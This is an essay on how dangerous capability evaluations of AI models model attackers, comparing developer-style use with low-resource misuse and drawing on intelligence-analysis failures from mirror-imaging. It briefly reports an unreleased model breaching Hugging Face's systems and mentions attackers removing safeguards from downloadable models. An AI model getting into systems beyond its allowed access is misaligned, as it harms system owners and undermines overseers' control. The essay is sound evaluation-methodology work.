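# Do dangerous capability evaluations assume attackers use models the way developers do?

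## What misuse tests measure and what developer-style use means

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm. AI companies and government institutes usually run these tests before a model is released, and they worry most about misuse involving biology, chemistry and computer intrusion. To design a test, they have to decide, openly or not, who the attacker is and how that person would use the model.

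Two invented users illustrate how much depends on that decision. Both have the same model and want to break into the same small company's network. One is a software engineer who runs the model as an agent, meaning in a loop with tools, so that it carries out many steps itself. She has written a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. She splits her goal into technical tasks, leaves the agent to make forty attempts overnight, and in the morning can tell which results work. The other user has no technical training and types questions into a chat window. He tries what the model suggests, gets an error message he doesn't understand, and pastes it back. Some of the replies are wrong, and he can't tell which. After an evening of this, he may have made some progress or given up.

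The engineer is engaged in developer-style use. She can choose models, write scaffolds, break a goal into technical tasks and check the output, which is roughly how the people who build and test models spend their working day. The man at the chat window is a low-resource attacker, someone with little relevant skill, money, equipment or outside help. A test built around how she uses models may or may not reveal much about him.

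### From a test result to a release decision

Companies act on test results through safety frameworks, published policies that tie levels of model capability to required safeguards. Anthropic (2023) released the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that September, and OpenAI followed in December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying a model that reaches the High capability level. For the next level, Critical, it also requires safeguards during development.

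OpenAI went through this process in the summer of 2026 with a model called Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company's tests and expert assessments could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by September 1 the company had concluded that Astra did reach the level, and had delayed parts of the development and release to strengthen its protections. OpenAI released the model broadly two days later, with the added safeguards described in its *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers was to have the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

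A worrying test result can change who gets a model and with what filters, without stopping its release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two configurations. Fable is for the general public and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is for vetted users, with some of those safeguards relaxed.

The two companies' thresholds also differ in whether they involve a human attacker. OpenAI's Critical level concerns attacks that the model can develop or carry out largely by itself. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns significant help to people "with basic technical backgrounds," such as an undergraduate science degree. A result from the engineer's setup bears fairly directly on OpenAI's threshold, but to apply it to Anthropic's, someone has to infer what a person with a science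 degree could do from what the engineer can do.

### Three ways to test

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, identifies three main methods and notes that each rests on its own assumptions about the attacker. One way to see those assumptions is to ask what stands in for the attacker in the test.

In an automated test, the model answers a fixed set of questions or works through tasks on a computer, and the testers score the output without close human supervision. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, has 322 questions about laboratory problems, written by virologists with doctoral-level training. Such tests are easy to repeat and make it simple to compare models. No attacker takes part, so the testers themselves try to get the model's best performance through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training, which is called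 elicitation. The score therefore reflects the model together with whatever the testers built around it.

An expert red team is a group of specialists who play the adversary to find weaknesses. They might develop a harmful scenario with the model's help and then rate how useful the model was. Anthropic's experts use a scale from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. A specialist notices when the model is wrong and knows which answers to pursue, which a non-specialist at a chat window can't do. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, also object that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely show what the same people could have done without the model.

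Uplift trials address that last gap. Researchers randomly assign similar people to do the same task either with the model or with ordinary tools such as web search. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) also count some studies without full randomization as uplift trials, as long as they compare performance with a counterfactual, meaning what people would have achieved without the model. Randomization lets researchers attribute a difference between the groups to the model, provided the groups stay separate and the model stays the same. The recruits stand in for attackers, so the results depend heavily on who is recruited. The task is also a substitute, because researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon. Trials can take months, and Anthropic sometimes omits them for models that do not advance the frontier.

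### What uplift means

Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Researchers can express it as the success rate with the model minus the success rate without it, or as the first rate divided by the second. If 10 of 100 people complete a task with ordinary tools, and 30 of 100 similar people complete it with the model, the uplift is 20 percentage points, or a ratio of 3.

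The choice between the difference and the ratio matters when we compare people with different skill levels. If the model raises the success rate of trained specialists from 60 to 80 percent, the difference is again 20 points but the ratio is only about 1.3. If it raises the success rate of novices from 1 to 5 percent, the difference is only 4 points but the ratio is 5. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it allows comparison between tasks scored on different scales. When nobody succeeds without the model, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a sign that the model has turned someone incapable into a viable threat. That interpretation can be wrong in a small trial, because even if 14 percent of people could do the task unaided, a control group of 20 would have no successes about one time in twenty.

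Both versions also depend on what "otherwise" includes. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview measured uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. The same performance would probably count as less uplift if measured against everything an attacker can find today, including older AI models. Organizations also define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts a RAND paper that counts any gain in human performance with the UK AI Safety Institute's focus on harmful tasks by bad actors. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant changes between versions of a model.

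A single uplift figure can therefore hide large differences between users if it doesn't specify who the user is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues for separate figures for each group. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, and are still limited by their expertise and physical skill. States may gain less relative to what they can already do, but even a modest gain by a state could matter more.

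### Six points of comparison

The table below breaks "developer-style" use into parts so that a test can be compared with an attacker. It regroups the six attributes Zhang uses to describe attackers (technical sophistication with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time) and adds the features of the test itself. The entries are illustrations, and real developers and attackers will often fall somewhere between them.

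| Point of comparison | A developer's version | A low-resource attacker's version |
|---|---|---|
| The person | An engineer or specialist with expert colleagues | One person or a few friends, untrained in the field |
| Access to models | Several models, including unreleased ones and versions without safeguards | A cheap public chatbot with its safeguards on, or a free model to download |
| Skill and setup | An agent in a custom scaffold, with prompts refined after each failure | Questions typed into an app on its default settings |
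| Time and resources | Weeks of paid work, a large computing budget, hundreds of attempts | Spare evenings, a monthly subscription, a handful of attempts |
| Task and goal | A technical task that someone has already defined | Money, revenge or attention, by whatever route looks easiest |
| Measure of success | A score against an answer key or an expert's rubric | A payment, some damage, or public alarm |

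The person and the setup need separate rows because people often know a field well without being skilled with AI, or the reverse. One of Zhang's example profiles is a radicalized graduate researcher who knows microbiology well but has barely gone beyond consumer chatbots. Another is a small criminal group that can build software around a model but knows little about its targets. Labeling both "moderately capable" would hide the fact that they need quite different things from the model. The setup row is also the most likely to change over time. Companies now sell agents as ordinary products, so a person who could never write a scaffold can use one that a developer wrote.

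Testers often have more access to a model than the public does. For example, Anthropic ran its red teaming and uplift trials on a version of the model without its usual safeguards, because refusals would otherwise have lowered the scores. An attacker who bypasses the safeguards, or removes them from a downloadable model, might have something close to that version.

Resources can change a result dramatically, and Zhang asks whether 5 attempts or 100 better reflect what an attacker can sustain. Say that a model succeeds on 5 percent of attempts and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95<sup>k</sup> for k attempts, which comes to 23 percent for five attempts and more than 99 percent for a hundred. But that figure is only useful to someone who can recognize the success when it comes. In a test, the answer key does this. The engineer can do it herself.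 If the man at the chat window has to pick one of the hundred answers blindly, his chance is still 5 percent. (He is better off where the world gives quick feedback. A password either works or it doesn't, whereas a mistake in a laboratory may stay hidden for weeks.)

The right-hand column differs from the left in more than capability, though. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) considers a low-skill lone actor who wants to cause a public disturbance, and suggests defining uplift to fit that person's limited means. Such a person may be content with a crude result that a specialist would count as a failure. A thief who finds one company too hard a target can try another. A developer-like test can therefore overstate what a low-resource attacker would achieve on the chosen task, and also miss easier kinds of harm that no one thought to test.

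### Three explanations for a developer-like test

A test may match the developer's column on most of these points for different reasons. The testers may not have known how attackers work and projected their own habits onto them, an error that intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging. They may have deliberately tested for an upper bound, the most that a capable attacker could get from the model. Or the assumption may be correct, because the attackers who matter do work like developers.

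More than one of these explanations can be true. Projection and the deliberate upper bound are claims about why testers made their choice, while correctness depends on what attackers do. Testers can be right without having considered attackers at all, or wrong despite careful reasoning. Assessing the explanations therefore requires evidence about both testers' reasons and attackers' behavior.

The best evidence of testers' reasons is what they wrote down beforehand. Zhang proposes that companies fill in a profile of the attacker before they test, much as medical researchers register a plan of analysis before a trial. A general statement of intent is weaker evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one policy that says testers should match their elicitation to the attackers' resources, and then calls for more detail about those resources.

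A test's design and the testers' interpretation of its score also help show whether they meant it as an upper bound. Testers who want an upper bound should make every relevant part of the setup strong, so it would be odd to combine an expert's scaffold with five attempts and a tiny budget. A low score in a true upper-bound test is reassuring about weaker attackers on the same task, but a high score doesn't show how well those attackers would do. If testers present a high score as a forecast for novices without further argument, projection becomes the more likely explanation.

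Testers' documentation can't establish whether attackers use models the way developers do. That takes records of actual misuse from companies, police and courts, which mostly cover attackers who were noticed. Experiments can help too. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers vary factors such as participants' familiarity with the model and the scaffolding available to them. If untrained people with a chat window do about as well as engineers with an agent, it hardly matters which group the testers had in mind, but if they do much worse, the engineers' scores are a poor guide to what untrained people can do with a chat window.

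## Mirror-imaging in intelligence analysis

The worry that testers project their own habits onto attackers has a history in intelligence work. Analysts try to predict what foreign governments and groups will do, usually from incomplete and sometimes deliberately misleading information. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book based on articles Heuer wrote for CIA analysts, describes a common mistake in which analysts who don't know how the other side thinks assume it will act as the United States would in the same circumstances. A sentence that begins "if I were running the Indian Government" is a sign of this mistake.

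In 1977, for example, US agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts dismissed it because South Africa had no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would be much use. As Heuer recalls, the people who knew least about the country were especially likely to argue this way. It may have been a sensible account of what an American strategist would want, but it said little about what the South African government wanted. (South Africa did build nuclear weapons, as its president disclosed in 1993.)

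Heuer accepts mirror-imaging when an analyst has no insight into the other side's thinking and nothing else to go on, but he warns against putting much confidence in the result.

Mirror-imaging is hard to avoid because people often don't notice they are doing it. The anthropologist Rob Johnston studied American intelligence agencies from the inside and conducted 489 interviews. His *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (2005) treats mirror-imaging as a form of ethnocentrism, the habit of judging other societies by the standards of one's own. Almost everyone agrees in the abstract that foreigners think differently, but an analyst who tries to "think like them" usually applies the logic of her own culture without realizing it, and doesn't see that any information is missing.

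Johnston illustrates this with a mistake of his own. As an American college student in 1989, he watched Chinese students occupy Tiananmen Square and expected the government to negotiate. He couldn't imagine soldiers killing the students because he couldn't imagine that happening in the United States. Years later he interviewed people in and around Beijing, and they kept bringing up the Cultural Revolution of the 1960s and 1970s, when student Red Guards had terrorized the country. They hadn't approved of the killings, but they had feared another period of chaos more.

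Knowing a lot about the adversary doesn't necessarily prevent mirror-imaging. Jack Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst, manager and teacher, argues this in "Why Bad Things Happen to Good Analysts," reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016). Experts on a foreign leader read his speeches, study biographies and talk to people who have met him, but some gaps remain. The experts want a coherent story, so they fill the gaps with what would make sense to someone with an American education. Davis even thinks expertise can make analysts slower to recognize an unusual event, because experts have more to unlearn.

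This seems to conflict with the South African case, in which the least knowledgeable people were the most prone to error, but the two observations probably concern different mistakes. Newcomers may judge an adversary by their own country's habits because they have little else to draw on, while experts may rely for too long on the adversary's past behavior. Only the first mistake is mirror-imaging in the strict sense, though the two can look much the same from the outside.

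### A four-part test

After a failure, it is tempting to blame mirror-imaging for any wrong prediction about an adversary. The accounts above suggest four conditions that should hold before we do:

1. **There was a gap in knowledge.** The analysts lacked good information about what the adversary intended or was able to do. If they had the information and ignored it, they made a different mistake.
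2. **The analysts' own practice filled the gap.** The assumption came from how they or their side would act. It did not come from the adversary's record, a general theory or a story that the adversary had planted.
3. **The assumption went unmarked.** Nobody labeled it as a guess that others should question. An analyst who writes "we are assuming that they would do as we would" has done roughly what Heuer recommends when nothing better is available.
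4. **The assumption was wrong in a way that mattered.** A correct assumption would have changed a conclusion or a decision.

### Cuba, September 1962

On September 19, 1962, US intelligence agencies issued an estimate of the Soviet military buildup in Cuba. They thought it unlikely that the Soviet Union would station strategic missiles there. On October 14, an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

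Sherman Kent headed the board responsible for the estimate. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Kent (1964) writes that the analysts knew Soviet arms shipments to Cuba had risen steeply but had no direct evidence of strategic missiles. The CIA's inspector general later found eight reports from observers on the ground that might have pointed to such weapons. Kent thought that two or three of these, at most, should have raised an alarm, and none had arrived by September 19.

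There was little evidence from earlier in the year either. In a memorandum that November, *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, the CIA officer Lehman (1962) wrote that the Soviet government must have made its decision by the spring. Lehman could cite only one trace of the early preparations, a personal message, intercepted in April, to a Russian in Cuba who had previously been at a Soviet missile range.

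Without direct evidence, the analysts relied mainly on precedent. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises and had never taken a risk like this one. Months earlier, the agencies already considered Soviet bases in the Caribbean unlikely "for some time to come," according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on a January 1962 estimate.

Arguing from Soviet precedent isn't mirror-imaging. Kent was irritated by critics who told him to look at the world through Soviet eyes, since his Soviet experts did that for a living. He explained the failure differently: "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake." In his view, the analysts had correctly judged how strongly the United States would react, but the Soviet leaders had misjudged it, and no method could reliably predict such a blunder.

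However, part of the reasoning does look like projection. The analysts sensed how angry Americans were about Cuba and assumed that Soviet leaders could too. They wrote in the estimate that the Soviets "evidently recognize" that an offensive base might provoke an American military response. With hindsight, Kent wondered whether Soviet leaders had looked at the Bay of Pigs and the Berlin Wall and concluded that American resolve was weakening. If so, the analysts were wrong to assume that Soviet leaders understood the American mood as they did.

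They may also have misjudged what Khrushchev was afraid of. Davis reports that CIA analysts eventually learned that Khrushchev thought refusing his military's demands to reduce the American nuclear advantage was more dangerous to his own position than ignoring American warnings. The alternatives to putting missiles in Cuba were expensive. Davis adds that the drafters may have been influenced by knowing that President Kennedy would welcome a reassuring conclusion.

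Cuba is therefore a partial case of mirror-imaging. Soviet leaders did think differently from how the analysts assumed, and the error mattered a great deal. The analysts made their reliance on precedent quite clear, noting that missiles would be incompatible with Soviet practice so far. But they did not flag their assumption that Soviet leaders understood the American mood, and used the word "evidently" to present it as apparent fact. Precedent probably misled them at least as much as projection did.

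### India, May 1998

US intelligence agencies failed to predict India's nuclear tests in May 1998. In the *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet* (1998), Tenet admitted the failure and said he had asked Admiral David Jeremiah to examine what had gone wrong.

The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, had just come to power, and its nuclear plans were public. American officials treated its platform like that of a Western party, as campaign promises that politicians quietly soften in office. They also couldn't see why India would give up economic benefits by testing. Jeremiah concluded that the BJP had meant what it said. The party was also in a hurry, since its previous government had lasted only 13 days.

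In 1995 and 1996, US agencies spotted preparations for an Indian nuclear test, and American diplomats probably helped prevent it. That episode showed India some of what the United States could see. In 1998, few Indian leaders knew of the plan, and public statements suggested there would be no test. Only one American analyst was regularly assigned to the problem. After the tests, ten analysts reviewed the material for about five days and were able to piece together some signs. But similar activity had gone on for much of the decade, so the signs would have been hard to interpret at the time.

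India fits the four conditions better than Cuba does. The analysts didn't know what the new government intended, so they assumed it would behave as politicians do at home. Jeremiah described this as an underlying mindset shared by the intelligence agencies and policymakers, which suggests that few people had stated it as an assumption. Heuer quotes him calling it the "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set." The mindset mattered because the agencies could have watched India more closely once the BJP took office.

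But projection was only part of the explanation. Jeremiah divided responsibility about equally between the intelligence failure and India's success in keeping its secret. He also doubted that an earlier warning would have let the United States prevent the tests.

### Egypt, October 1973

The third case concerns a weaker adversary and the tools it needed. On October 6, 1973, CIA analysts told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that war between Israel and its neighbors Egypt and Syria was unlikely. He had learned from other sources hours earlier that it had already started.

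As Davis tells it, the analysts knew that both Arab armies had mobilized, but explained the movements as exercises or as precautions against an Israeli attack. Israel had destroyed most of Egypt's air force in 1967, and the analysts believed Egypt would need several more years to rebuild it before it could fight. They also assumed that shrewd authoritarian leaders don't start wars they know they will lose.

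But Egypt planned to counter Israel's aircraft over the battlefield with Soviet surface-to-air missiles instead of its own air force. It also had a more limited goal than the analysts supposed. President Anwar Sadat hoped that a war would restart negotiations over the Sinai, which Egypt had lost in 1967, and he was convinced that he would lose power if he didn't take the risk.

The evidence for mirror-imaging is weaker here than in the Indian case. American analysts might easily have assumed that Egypt needed air power because their own country relies on it in war. But they may instead have picked up the mistake from Israeli intelligence, which was much closer to the scene and also believed that Egypt had to wait for new aircraft, or from Sadat's government, which ran a deception campaign to encourage that belief.

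It is easier to see how the belief survived. A supervisor explained ten years later that his analysts had decided not to panic until they saw a certain sign. When it appeared, they waited for another, then a third, and by then the war had begun. Heuer cites Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five surprise attacks, which found that whenever reports of preparations conflicted with a broad assumption about the adversary's intentions, the assumption took precedence. Because Ben-Zvi looked only at intelligence failures, his study can't show how often such assumptions are right.

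### When projection is reasonable

The main objection is that using yourself as evidence about other people can be rational. This argument comes from a debate in psychology over the "false consensus effect." Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *False consensus effect*, reported that people who would do something tend to give higher estimates of how many others would do it than people who wouldn't. The effect looked like an error because the two groups' differing estimates can't both be right about the same population.

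In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes replied that the difference could be justified. As Krueger and Clement (1994) explain in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, your own choice is a sample of one person, which is still some evidence. Dawes (1999) complained that even some professors of psychology failed to understand this.

The calculation is short. Let p be the share of a population that would make a certain choice, and suppose you have no idea what p is, so that you treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. (Statisticians call this a uniform prior.) Your best estimate of p is the average, 1/2. Now you notice that you would make the choice yourself. That is more likely if p is high, so Bayes's rule tells you to weight each possible value in proportion to p. The probability density becomes 2p, and the new average is

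∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> p × 2p dp = 2/3.

Someone who would choose differently should reach 1/3 by the same reasoning, so the two of you disagree by 33 percentage points even though neither has made a mistake.

The effect shrinks quickly once there is other evidence. With the same prior, if k out of n people choose as you would, the estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose you observe 20 other people and 4 of them choose as you would. Without counting yourself, the estimate is 5/22, or about 23 percent. If you count yourself, 5 out of 21 people choose that way and the estimate is 6/23, or about 26 percent. Your own choice now moves the estimate by about 3 points, compared with 17 when it was the only evidence you had.

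This reasoning only works if you belong to the population you are asking about. If you draw a blue chip from an urn, you learn about the chips in that urn but not those in the urn next to it. An American analyst wasn't drawn from the population of Soviet leaders, so her own preferences may not be evidence of theirs, in which case her estimate should stay at 1/2.

In an intermediate case, there might be a one-in-ten chance that the adversaries behave like the analyst's own group, and otherwise her choice is unrelated to theirs. Her estimate should then be 1/10 × 2/3 + 9/10 × 1/2, or about 52 percent, so it barely changes. If she has seen 20 real adversaries, 4 of whom acted as she would, she should use 5/22, leaving herself out of the count because she doesn't belong in the sample.

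Johnston came to see his mistake about Tiananmen Square partly as a sampling error. He cites a 1987 survey that asked 1,373 Chinese people what democracy meant. Only about 10 percent chose the answers he would have considered central, electing leaders and limiting their power. Those who did tended to be young, urban and in college. He had understood the people in the square reasonably well, but they were a poor sample of the Chinese population.

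Experiments also suggest that people project their own views onto others more than is statistically justified. Krueger and Clement showed 122 students at Brown University 40 statements from a personality test. The students said whether they agreed with each one and later estimated how many adults in general would agree. Relative to the true percentages, their estimates tended to be higher for statements they agreed with. The researchers warned some students about the bias beforehand and gave some the correct percentage after every estimate. Neither measure noticeably reduced the bias, nor did the two combined. In another experiment, the bias persisted even when students had information from 20 randomly chosen people who all agreed with one another.

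These results can't be applied directly to intelligence analysts, though. In earlier work that Krueger and Clement describe, people projected too much onto the general population and onto their own gender, but not onto groups they didn't belong to. For an analyst, an adversary is clearly such a group. The experiments show that projection is common and persistent, but they don't show that analysts project onto adversaries.

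People may also project what they know, as the American analysts seem to have done over Cuba. Pelham describes a study of game-show contestants who had to guess how many people in the audience knew the answer to a question. Contestants who knew the answer guessed too high, even though it cost them money. They overestimated most when the question was difficult and few other people knew the answer.

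People can make a similar mistake when they judge how hard a task is for others. *Individual Reasoning* (Spellman, 2011) describes an experiment in which people predicted how difficult others would find anagrams such as FSCAR. Those who had to solve an anagram from scratch predicted fairly well. Those who had already seen the answer in a list of words, whether or not they remembered it, solved the anagram faster and predicted poorly because they used their own speed as a guide. Those who saw the answer printed beside the anagram predicted well, because they knew their own experience was useless and looked for other clues.

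### The opposite mistake

An analyst determined not to mirror-image can go too far and treat the adversary as completely alien. Kent recalls an intelligence service that set up an imitation Kremlin staff, which included some former Communists. The members learned to imitate a doctrine instead of the people who ran the country, and they soon produced impeccable Marxist solutions to Soviet problems. Kent thought no actual Soviet leader would have taken these solutions seriously.

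Treating all adversaries as one group causes similar problems. Heuer notes that many Americans saw "international Communism" as a single movement controlled by Moscow, and so played down the 1948 split between Stalin and Yugoslavia's leader, Tito. He is also suspicious of analysts who call a foreign government irrational, because they have often judged its decisions by American values, found they made no sense, and stopped looking for the reasons.

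Another way to overcorrect is to assume that the adversary will do everything in its power. Kent understood that such worst-case estimates are appealing because they protect analysts from accusations of complacency. But he expected readers either to stop listening after too many false alarms or to be frightened into paralysis or a terrible decision. He objected to analysts presenting worst cases as predictions, so his objection doesn't apply to a deliberate upper bound.

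Mirror-imaging can also lead analysts to overestimate an adversary. In 2002, US intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Davis partly blames a failure to understand Saddam Hussein's fears. Saddam was deliberately vague about whether he had such weapons because he worried more about Iran learning that he didn't than about the United States believing that he did. An analyst who assumed that any leader without the weapons would hurry to prove he had none could easily take this vagueness as a sign that Saddam had them.

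### Do the remedies work?

To catch these mistakes, Heuer recommends that analysts find the few assumptions on which a conclusion depends and try to disprove them. Reviewers from another branch can help because they are less likely to share the same blind spots. Heuer also suggests "thinking backwards", in which analysts suppose that an event they consider unlikely has happened and then explain how it came about. Jeremiah wanted the agencies to bring in outside experts more systematically, especially after a major change such as the BJP's election victory.

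Simply warning people about the bias seems to do little. Davis repeats a comparison with optical illusions, which still fool people who know they are illusions. Krueger and Clement's results agree with this. Spellman adds that most errors of reasoning affect experts as well as beginners and are hard to correct. The anagram experiment suggests that a warning may work better when it shows people exactly what has contaminated their judgment and they have something else to rely on.

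More information doesn't reliably correct mirror-imaging. Heuer describes an experiment in which eight experienced racing handicappers predicted the results of 40 horse races, first with 5 pieces of information about each horse and then with 10, 20 and 40. On average, they became no more accurate, but they grew steadily more confident. Heuer thinks information helps most when it corrects a crucial fact or changes an analyst's view of which facts matter. In 1973, learning that Egypt planned to fight without air superiority would have been more useful than another count of its aircraft.

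Heuer and others strongly support role-playing, and Heuer insists that people must act out the part, not just imagine it. Johnston saw how this can fail when he served on a red team for the US Defense Department. Seven of the team's 11 members had doctorates, nine were white men, and only one had grown up in the region the team was meant to represent. He kept interrupting to say that the adversary wouldn't act that way, that a scenario was far too complex, or that a tactic needed too much direct communication. The others largely ignored him, apparently because he had no academic credentials, and the imaginary adversary often behaved like an educated, middle-class American.

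This is one participant's account, and the team's scenarios couldn't be checked against a real attack. Still, the team had the knowledge it needed to correct itself and didn't use it. Johnston proposes training analysts in a country's language and then having them live among its people, rather than on an American military base or in a Western hotel.

The CIA has also promoted more formal techniques, such as having a devil's advocate argue against the prevailing view, or an "analysis of competing hypotheses", in which analysts compare the evidence with several explanations at once. Davis came to believe in these methods after some 20 years as an analyst, but he bases his case for them on experience and hindsight. He writes that they *might* have exposed the assumptions behind past failures. He also says analysts usually keep their original judgment after a challenge, which could mean that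 the judgment was sound or that the challenge made no difference.

It is hard to find out how often mirror-imaging misleads analysts, partly because agencies mostly study their disasters. Johnston points out that a method that works 99 times out of 100 can be blamed for its one failure if nobody examines the successes. He recommends the US Army's practice of after-action reviews, in which participants go over what happened whether or not the operation succeeded. If intelligence agencies recorded their assumptions and reviewed all their major estimates this way, they could learn how often adversaries acted as the analysts themselves would have.

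## What company policies and reporting standards say about the attacker

AI companies state some of their assumptions about attackers, mostly in their published safety frameworks. The people who design a company's tests may make different assumptions, but outsiders can at least question the published ones.

Zhang surveyed the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by April 21, 2026. He collected every phrase describing who might misuse a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and compared the companies' wording.

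Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, gave the most detailed description of an attacker. It worried that a "talented Computer Science undergrad" with three months and $1 million worth of computing would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. A tester could use this description because it specifies the attacker's education, deadline and budget.

Most of the other descriptions are vaguer. Several companies, including Anthropic, mainly describe the attacker's education. For biological and chemical weapons, Microsoft distinguishes a "medium-skilled" attacker with a science or engineering education from an expert with a doctorate. Amazon describes a cyberattacker with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking. Meta refers to "low and moderate skill actors" and Google DeepMind to "low to medium resourced actors," but the boundaries between these levels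 are unclear.

Zhang found no description of an attacker in either area for Cohere, NAVER or Nvidia. He also found no description of a cyberattacker in Anthropic's policies, although the company had withheld its Mythos model from general release because of cybersecurity concerns. Major developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have mostly not published descriptions either. Zhang names DeepSeek and MiniMax as examples.

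A company that doesn't describe an attacker in its framework may still have a detailed description in an internal document. The survey's quotations also lack some context. One from Google DeepMind, for instance, is about whether an attacker could steal a model.

Still, almost all the descriptions leave out how well the attacker can use AI. Only the entry for G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, mentions ways of working with a model, such as writing better prompts or running it as an agent. A tester could learn from most of the others roughly how much science the attacker has studied, but not whether to test the model in a chat window or a custom scaffold.

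### OpenAI's wording

OpenAI's framework, last updated in April 2025, describes an attacker for biology but barely describes one for cybersecurity. A model reaches the High level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives "novices" enough help to create a known threat, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background." A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that this threshold could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them.

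For cybersecurity, one way a model can reach the Critical level is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. If a model could do that, the attacker's skill would hardly matter. But when OpenAI announced that Astra had reached this level, it wrote that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access." OpenAI's engineers can provide those much more easily than a person with a chat window can.

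This wording may soon change, because OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The announcement followed the first warnings about Astra and a breach in which another unreleased OpenAI model got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Describing an attacker in full

Zhang divides each of his six attributes into four or five tiers. The radicalized graduate researcher mentioned earlier has this profile:

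| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | The graduate researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into an existing app | Makes breakthroughs in AI | Tier 2 of 5: runs models independently |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery of the field | Tier 3 of 5: has some specific expertise |
| Organizational capacity | One to four people who do everything | An institution of 100 or more | Tier 1 of 5: works alone |
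| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, specialized facilities | Tier 2 of 4: shares a university laboratory |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Tier 1 of 5: under $1,000 |
| Time horizon | Less than a day | Six months or more | Tier 4 of 5: one to six months |

"Technical sophistication" here means skill with AI models. The man at the chat window is in the first tier. People in the second can run a model on equipment they control, those in the third build agents and other software around it, and those in the fourth can alter its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Developer-style use therefore begins at about the third tier, which includes the engineer who left her agent running overnight.

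A profile like this can change the design of a test. The graduate researcher already knows much of the biology, so a quiz on biological facts would probably reveal little about how the model could help. Zhang suggests instead testing whether the model helps with planning and logistics, and recruiting participants with doctorates rather than second-year undergraduates.

The example also appears to contain a mistake. Zhang puts the researcher in the second tier for AI skill but describes someone with little experience beyond consumer apps, who would belong in the first. A tester would need to know which person to imitate, because someone in the second tier could download a model and run it without the safeguards of a public chatbot. The inconsistency is easy to spot because Zhang wrote down both the description and the tier.

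The tiers for money and time draw on records of real attacks, mostly by terrorists. One study Zhang uses covers 40 jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. By his estimates, the September 11 attacks cost about $900,000, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin program. For time, he uses 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, in which about a fifth of the attackers planned for ten days or less. These records are only rough guides to AI misuse, especially for cyberattacks.

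Even so, Magic's attacker looks odd, with a student's skills but more money for computing alone than the September 11 attackers spent on their whole plot. Some criminals have that much. Zhang puts the ransomware group Conti in the $1 million to $10 million tier. But a million dollars of computing, a routine expense for an AI company, would be a huge one for most terrorists. Magic may have assumed that the attacker could afford what an AI company can, or it may have chosen a high figure to be cautious, and we can't tell which from the description alone.

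The six attributes also leave out what the attacker wants. Zhang chose them to capture what attackers can do, so the profile has no row for ideological commitment, even though he attributes it to the graduate researcher. This is a significant gap if the worry is mirror-imaging. In 1998 American analysts knew that India could test a nuclear weapon but misjudged whether it would want to. Testers could fill in all six rows correctly and still choose a task that the attacker would never attempt.

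### The case for testing the upper bound

Five of the attributes have five tiers and the other has four, which makes 12,500 possible attackers. No company could test each one separately, so a single test of the upper bound is more practical.

OpenAI says its testers use the model's most capable settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the testers should also try training the model further. The aim is to "approximate the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors."

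One reason to test this way is that some releases can't be undone. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't get them back, monitor how people use them or add better safeguards to every copy. Zhang therefore thinks open-weight developers have the greatest need to consider attackers before release. The argument is weaker when a company runs the model on its own servers, because it can tighten the filters or cut off a user, though it still can't take back help an attacker has already received.

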